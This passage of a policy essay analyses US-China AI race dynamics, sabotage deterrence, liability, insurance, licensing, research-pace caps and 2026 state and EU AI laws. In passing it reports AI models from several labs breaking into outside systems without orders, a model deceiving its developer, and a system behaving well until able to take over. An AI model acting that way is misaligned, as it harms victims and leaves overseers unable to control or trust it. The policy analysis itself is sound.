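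Chinese officials have reasons to make this mistake. Their own government stopped Ant Group's share sale, so they may assume that Washington could stop a lab if it wanted to, and therefore that it has approved every dangerous model that reaches the market. The NSA now reviews some models before release without publicising it, which makes this reading more plausible.

The companies' leaders also talk like participants in a national contest. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In an August 2026 essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither man speaks for the United States, but a Chinese planner who had to prepare for the worst could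 not ignore their statements.

If China read the labs' speed as American policy, it would be more likely to race or prepare an attack than to make concessions. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make governments quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures protecting a country's nuclear weapons. He may be right, but that would reassure Chinese leaders only if they were confident of it while American executives were predicting lasting superiority.

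### Why the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear deterrence works because the destruction comes in response to an attack, so each side can avoid it by not attacking. If neither attacks, and nobody makes a terrible mistake, both survive. A larger threatened disaster is therefore a stronger reason for restraint.

A race to deploy powerful AI lacks this feature in Tan's model, because the rival deploys anyway and holding back makes a player no safer. Similarly, the labs in the example above give a state little leverage because a concession does not change the danger.

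Fear of a shared disaster can do more to encourage restraint before a race begins than after. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can still choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Two governments may therefore find it easier to reach an agreement early than in the last months before deployment.

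Schelling's distinction between two kinds of threat suggests the same conclusion. It is easier to keep a rival from starting something than to make it stop, because in the first case the state making the threat can simply wait for the rival to move. Nuclear weapons are mostly used to keep rivals from starting something, while a state that wanted to use AI risk to make China give up an existing programme would be attempting the harder task.

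### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the case for an American race to superintelligence and turn its own assumptions against it. People who favour a race generally assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find three dangers that a racing state would have to get past:

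- **War.** If the technology could make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which is when control is hardest.
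- **Power at home.** Whoever controlled the system could probably override the courts, Congress and elections that the project was supposed to protect.

Under these assumptions, the two states are in what Katzke and Futerman call a *trust dilemma*. Each would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to race. The two-lab race had the same structure when a catastrophe would cost each lab $2 trillion.

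If America and China are in a trust dilemma, China already prefers mutual restraint and lacks only confidence that America will hold back too, so frightening China is the wrong approach. Each American lab that speeds up is evidence that America won't hold back. In that case, company risk-taking weakens the state's bargaining position by making America's promise of restraint less believable.

Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could provide the missing confidence. Inspections have worked best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have little use in the ordinary economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to fit that description. This expectation is the weakest part of their argument, because the companies now closest to superintelligence train their most dangerous models in the same data centres as their ordinary products, and partly for the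 same customers. An inspector could probably find the data centre but might struggle to tell which training run broke the agreement.

The argument also depends on its first assumption, that AI can give someone a decisive advantage. If AI spreads slowly and gives nobody such an advantage, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, China has much less reason to attack or to make concessions, and the case for racing fails too. If superintelligence is important enough to give Washington great leverage, it is probably also important enough to make the race extremely dangerous.

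### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different use of threats. They argued that if one country bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and in the worst case they could bomb the data centres. If every country expects this, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

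This threat is better designed than any the labs create by accident. It comes with a demand to stop the bid for dominance, and a state that complies can expect its data centres to survive. The government making the threat can also decide not to attack. Faster progress by American labs does not strengthen America's own threat against other states, and it makes American data centres a more likely target.

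Critics have focused on whether a government could know when to strike. Progress towards superintelligence, unlike a missile launch, has no obvious starting point. A country that waits for clear evidence may be too late, but acting on weak evidence may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, also questioned how stable such a system would be. Developers could spread their work over many sites, and a better training method might exist only in a few researchers' heads.

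Whether a country gains by attempting a secret project depends heavily on how likely its rivals are to detect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country would gain 100 if the project succeeded and lose 30 if rivals caught and sabotaged it. It gains by trying unless its rivals would catch it more than 77 per cent of the time (100 × 23% and 30 × 77% are both about 23). If it would lose only 10 from sabotage, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. The example shows why defenders of the idea want more openness about large data centres, and why the idea fits badly with labs that keep their best models secret.

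Private companies make the scheme harder to run. If China threatened to attack a project unless Washington stopped it, Washington would need to be able to stop it. Schelling observed that a driver who threatens a collision has to hope the other driver is in control of the car. A government that could not make its labs comply might see them attacked over a project it had never decided to pursue.

Governments may still threaten sabotage if they become frightened enough, whether or not anyone recommends it. That is a good reason to agree in advance on what would count as a bid for dominance, but it does not make a company's unapproved rush towards superintelligence any more useful to its home country.

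### What the recent diplomacy suggests

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, show the problem with negotiating several disputes at once. American officials raised the misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrower subject was much easier because each side could support the principle without giving up a product or trading it for anything else.

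The US-China hotline of September 2026 also has a narrow purpose. A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow a lab down or make a concession more likely. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An equivalent for AI could matter a great deal if an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, because American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the break-in and perhaps help stop it.

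They could do so only if they knew, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic recognised its own models' break-ins at the time. A hotline would have helped little in those cases unless the victim called first. It would work better with a rule requiring labs to report such incidents to the government within hours.

Chinese reactions to American proposals for a slower pace may not show whether China would agree to one. Amodei's plan leaves agreement with authoritarian governments until its last step, so China has nothing to accept or refuse yet. Beijing could therefore make a friendly statement without giving up much, and a hostile one might really be about chips. It would be better evidence if a Chinese lab delayed a training run, or if China extended its security assessments to models that companies use only internally, which the 2023 rules exempt.

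Britain is trying a wider forum, the G20. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China already belong to the G20, so neither would have to join a group founded by the other.

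Disclosure would help each country see the danger, and independent checks could make promises easier to believe. Those are two of the things missing from the labs' supposed leverage. But the announced list contains no limit on pace, and Trump has told foreign leaders that he opposes robust regulation. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Britain could strengthen its position by passing such a law, because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and a British inspector there would set a useful precedent.

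Some supporters of an American pause think it would do more than any of this because it would show Beijing that Washington is serious. They have a point, since a pause costs money and is therefore better evidence of fear than a speech. If the government ordered the pause and every lab obeyed, it would also prove that Washington can keep a promise to restrain its labs, which is the promise China currently has most reason to doubt.

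Anthropic's six-week delay serves neither purpose well, since the company chose it alone and it probably postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The reported pause in cryptography research comes closer because the government asked for it. But officials arranged it in secret, so they are very unlikely to have meant it as a message to Beijing.

A pause could also fail even if it convinced Chinese leaders that the Americans were sincere. If they believe the danger is small, they may conclude that the Americans are mistaken and use the time to catch up. Washington would then have given away its lead, the best thing it had to trade. A short pause with a published end date would limit that loss. The government could have inspectors confirm that every American lab had stopped, say which Chinese step would extend the pause, and let the labs resume if China had not taken that step by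 the deadline.

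## Choosing rules that return the risk to those who take it

A pause gives legislators time to write rules, but they need to finish before it ends. The right rules depend on which problem they want to fix. A lab that has to pay for its accidents may still hide them, and an inspector who sees a danger may have no power to slow the labs down. Most proposals for governing frontier labs deal with only one or two of these problems.

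| What has gone wrong | Which rules address it | When they work | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs don't pay for harm they could afford | Strict liability | Victims find out who hurt them and sue | Disasters that cost more than the lab is worth |
| Labs couldn't pay for the worst harm | Damages for near misses, compulsory insurance | Small accidents come first, or insurers can inspect | Extinction without warning |
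| Labs know things outsiders don't | Incident reports, audits, embedded evaluators, whistleblower protection | Somebody can act on the information | The race |
| Labs hurry because their rivals do | Waiting periods, computing caps, research-share rules | The rule binds every leading lab and inspectors can check it | Foreign rivals |
| The public hasn't agreed to the risk | Licences from a regulator who answers to elected officials | The regulator can judge the danger and refuse | Officials' own mistakes |

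### Making labs pay for near misses

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, as a demolition firm does when its explosives crack a neighbour's wall. If this rule applied to frontier labs, courts would not have to define reasonable care for them, and labs would also pay for harm that such care would not have prevented.

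But a court can't take more from a lab than the lab has. In the earlier example, a lab worth $2 trillion ran a 1 per cent chance of a $20 trillion disaster, which left other people with $180 billion of the expected harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to recover such sums in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, so that the lab pays before a real one can bankrupt it or stop the courts from working.

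Suppose the dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of first causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If a court would charge the lab $360 billion after that accident, the lab expects to pay an extra $180 billion (0.5 × 360), which brings its expected loss up to society's. If the $15 billion precaution that the lab skipped under ordinary damages halves both risks, it would now reduce the lab's expected loss by $100 billion.

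The plan works less well if warnings are rare. If the smaller accident had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, the court would have to charge $3.6 trillion, which the lab doesn't have. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that small accidents come before large ones for some dangers, but a system that behaved well until it was able to take over would give no such warning.

American law would probably have to change too. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, punitive damages under Weil's approach would be 360 times the compensation.

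Critics of liability also object that courts act too late. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in March 1989. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court cut them to about $500 million in 2008. Defenders of liability can answer that fear of a later verdict makes companies take care today, but this holds only if a company expects money to still matter to it 19 years later. Some lab leaders expect AI to remake the economy long before then, so a distant verdict of uncertain size may matter little to them compared with leading the race next year.

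State legislators have mostly moved away from liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the fight over California's SB 1047, bills in several states emphasized transparency more and liability less.

### When compulsory insurance makes a lab safer

Suppose a law makes a lab buy $100 billion of disaster cover for a year, and the lab has a 1 per cent chance of needing it. A fair premium is $1 billion. If the insurer can see that better monitoring would halve the risk, it can charge $500 million instead, and the lab should be willing to spend up to $500 million on it. An insurer that can't tell a careful lab from a careless one has to charge both the same. The lab then saves nothing by being careful, and the insurer would pay for a disaster, so the law moves the loss to the insurer without reducing it.

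Insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's inspections and prices reduce harm by more than the cover increases it by encouraging carelessness. Insurers can also require clients to pay part of any loss, or can fund safety research. In other industries, insurers have failed to reduce harm because they underpriced risk to win customers or helped clients meet formal requirements without becoming safer.

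Trout argues that insurance adds the most where a disaster would hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty products. Trout therefore favours a law that covers only catastrophes and applies to a few major developers, rather than a broad requirement with low limits and loose conditions. The law would bar each developer from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, and would encourage them all to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. With a single insurer, a lab could not shop around for the laxest inspector. Each lab would also help to pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful.

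The US nuclear industry has had something similar since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Since January 2024, each reactor site has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The owners owe nothing above that, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for another 40 years.

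The Price-Anderson scheme gives every reactor owner a financial stake in the others' safety, and victims know whom to claim from. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, several times the American fund. In an accident of that size, the scheme would shift most of the loss to taxpayers and victims. The government can accept this partly because nobody may run a reactor without a licence.

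An AI version would leave a much wider gap between the money pledged and the possible damage. If three labs each pledged $100 billion, they would cover 1.5 per cent of a $20 trillion disaster. The pledges would still cover the damage from the kind of attack on the internet that Amodei fears, and an insurer with $300 billion at stake would have good reason to insist on closely inspecting how the labs train their models.

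### Asking permission first

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for licensing frontier AI, tells this story because the following year Congress made drug companies show that a new medicine was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies the same idea to AI, with a process based mainly on how aviation officials approve a new type of aircraft:

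1. Before a large training run, the lab tells the regulator what it plans to build and how capable it expects the model to be. The regulator checks the lab's security and authorises the run.
2. During training, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy, and the lab proposes an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the lab runs the experiments, and the regulator decides whether and how it may deploy the model.
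4. After release, the lab has to keep up the agreed safeguards.

The first step matters most for loss of control, which could begin before a lab has anything to sell. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for outside testing and a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he wanted that power to cover internal training and use as well. This large change makes the proposal fit the danger he describes much better.

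Officials could abuse such a power, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. Amodei would limit it to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three, and would add protection against political favouritism. Lifland also supports the power but expects disputes over judgement calls under any procedure, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

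Unlike damages and insurance, a licence also addresses consent, because it lets someone who answers to elected officials refuse a gamble before it starts. Legislators could improve on this by writing the highest acceptable risk into the law, so that voters would know how much danger their representatives had accepted.

Bank supervision shows how compulsory embedded evaluators might work. Government examiners work full-time on the largest American banks, read documents the public never sees and can order changes. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Fed lifted the limit in June 2025, once the bank had fixed enough of its controls. An AI regulator could similarly freeze a lab's research computing until the lab fixed a safety problem.

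Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to the bank, but 31 of their warnings were still unresolved when it collapsed in March 2023. Besides access, an evaluator inside a lab needs a deadline for the lab to resolve each warning and an official who has to act when the lab misses it.

Regulators will know less than the labs at first, so detailed rules could easily require the wrong things. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad duties, such as making AI safe and secure, under close supervision. Regulators could add specific rules as they learn. Broad duties adapt better to new methods, but they cost more to enforce and give regulators more room for favouritism. The risk of favouritism is a good reason to publish decisions wherever security allows.

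### Who might capture the regulator

*Regulatory capture* happens when officials start to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In a bad example from aviation, the usual model for AI licensing, US officials let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably have to rely even more on the labs' staff and tests.

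Capture can weaken a rule or turn it into a barrier against newcomers. The evidence from recent state laws points more to weakening. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

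Licensing would be a bigger barrier than these laws, since a large lab can afford years of paperwork and a new one may not be able to. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small companies, but it would also exempt a new lab with billions from investors and no revenue. A threshold based on spending on computing power would match the danger better.

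### Three ways to slow every lab at once

None of the rules above directly removes a lab's reason to hurry. Legislators who want to slow the pace could make labs wait before using each new model for research, or cap the computing power labs use for research, either at a fixed amount or at a share of their total.

| Rule | What inspectors have to check | How a lab might get round it |
|---|---|---|
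| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Which model the researchers are using | Improve models in steps too small to count as new |
| Cap on research computing | How much computing power goes to research | Record research as work for customers |
| Common research share | Research computing and total computing | Record research as safety work, or build more data centres |

AI already helps with small jobs at the labs, such as filtering data, and could soon build its own successor without people. Amodei wants a waiting period to set a limit between the two. During the wait, labs could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland, who favors a longer compulsory wait, estimates that 60 to 90 days would gain two to five months, depending on the milestone, compared with two to four weeks for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

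A cap on research computing restricts a lab more as its total computing power grows. Suppose a lab's computing power doubles every six months and half of it goes to research. If a regulator capped research at today's amount, it would use a quarter of the total after six months and an eighth after a year. The lab could sell the rest to customers. Lifland prefers such caps to Amodei's plan to block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. One advantage of caps is that officials can count chips more easily than they can assess how dangerous a model is.

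A research-share rule is weaker than it looks, because the permitted amount of research grows with the lab's data centres. Gan's model includes a formula for how long the most dangerous stretch of development would take at different shares:

| Share of computing power each lab uses for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the assumed race) | 18 months | 75% |
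| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% (the best common rule) | 69 months | 6% |

Halving research delays the end of the takeoff by only four months, partly because the slower labs have more computing power by the time they reach the later stages. The estimated chances of catastrophe rest on Gan's assumptions, so only the overall pattern is of much use to a legislator. It suggests that a modest limit on research helps, but even a tenfold cut might leave a great deal of danger.

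### Why the labs can't simply agree

The labs might prefer to agree among themselves to slow down, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone who loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading carmakers for agreeing to delay pollution controls. A deal to delay better AI models could look similar, although it would be meant to reduce a danger.

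Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to stop racing would have to make a very similar claim.

Labs would have more freedom to write shared safety standards. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Even so, the White House accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise legal concerns. Gan wants officials to treat agreements on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption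 would be harmless.

The simplest solution is for Congress to set the pace itself. Companies that obey the same law have not conspired, and they may lobby for it together. Congress could also exempt a narrow agreement on pace from competition law, with officials present and no discussion of prices or customers. Until Congress does one of these, lab leaders can fairly say that competition law prevents coordination, but they can still ask for a law.

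### What labs must do in December 2026

| Place | Status | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, regular summaries of risks inside the lab, whistleblower protection | Licences, insurance, new liability, compulsory audits, speed limits |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar plans and summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, a filing with a new state office | The same, plus whistleblower protection |
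| European Union (AI Act) | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, reduction of large-scale risks, reports of serious incidents | Licences, insurance, speed limits |
| US federal government | No law on frontier AI safety | Nothing beyond general law; testing and the White House accord are voluntary | All the instruments above |

These laws mostly address hidden information. California's law, as enacted (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), lets the state's attorney general fine a large lab that breaks its own published safety plan. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only while it stays in the plan. A lab may rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in February Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without breaking this law.

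The reporting rules also have a large gap. California's SB 53 requires a lab to report an incident only if it kills or injures people, does more than $1 billion of damage, or involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little damage, and lawyers could dispute whether the deception met that standard. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to tell California about the best-known AI accident of the year. New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines a reportable incident in almost the same way.

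California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at that rate of earning. EU officials can also have a model withdrawn from the market, although the Act mostly does not regulate the research a lab does before selling anything.

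Neither state law lets victims sue over a violation. EU member states, however, have until 9 December to adopt rules that make companies strictly liable when defective software injures people or damages their property. These rules protect only individuals, so a business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

Some states are adding outside checks. Illinois passed a law in mid-2026 that requires independent audits, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two California laws from September that set criteria for independent verifiers and create a register of auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported the California laws, but a software trade group objected that the state was writing its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

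California may soon require more than transparency. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the state's plans for mandatory standards and oversight.

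Federal officials could still undo much of this. A presidential order from December 2025 tells agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A House draft covered by Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft from Senate negotiators. It would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That could be a good trade for the public, but it would be a bad one if negotiators kept the override and dropped the duty of care and the power to block models.

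### The case against strict rules

A rule that delays dangerous AI also delays useful AI. Under the earlier, very generous assumption that AI would immediately halve the world's deaths, a five-month delay would save lives on average only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and thinks safety research is working should readily accept the delay, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 should reject it, because even eliminating that risk would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points.

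Opponents also warn that labs or their work would move abroad. A lab can't easily escape the rules by moving its offices, since New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, and the EU's covers models sold there. Data centres are hard to move too. The more serious worry is that Chinese labs would continue while American ones waited. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, a delay of up to five months could erase the American lead, unless it slowed Chinese labs as well.

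The hardest problem is measurement. Suppose five in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 per cent of them but also fails 20 per cent of the safe ones. A regulator who relied on it would block four dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. *Certified Safe* lists unreliable experiments among the main obstacles to its plan, along with labs that secretly use unapproved models internally.

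AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Amodei held a similar view in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but he now believes the risks are clear enough for binding rules. The summer's break-ins support him on cyberattacks, since several labs' models did real damage without anyone ordering it. They are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which officials still have no good way to test.

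Poor tests are a reason to choose penalties that officials can reverse. A failed test could lead to a 60-day delay and a second evaluation, so the maker of a safe model that failed would lose two months instead of the whole product. Poor tests also strengthen the case for waiting periods and computing caps, because an inspector can check a date or count chips without knowing how dangerous the next model will be.
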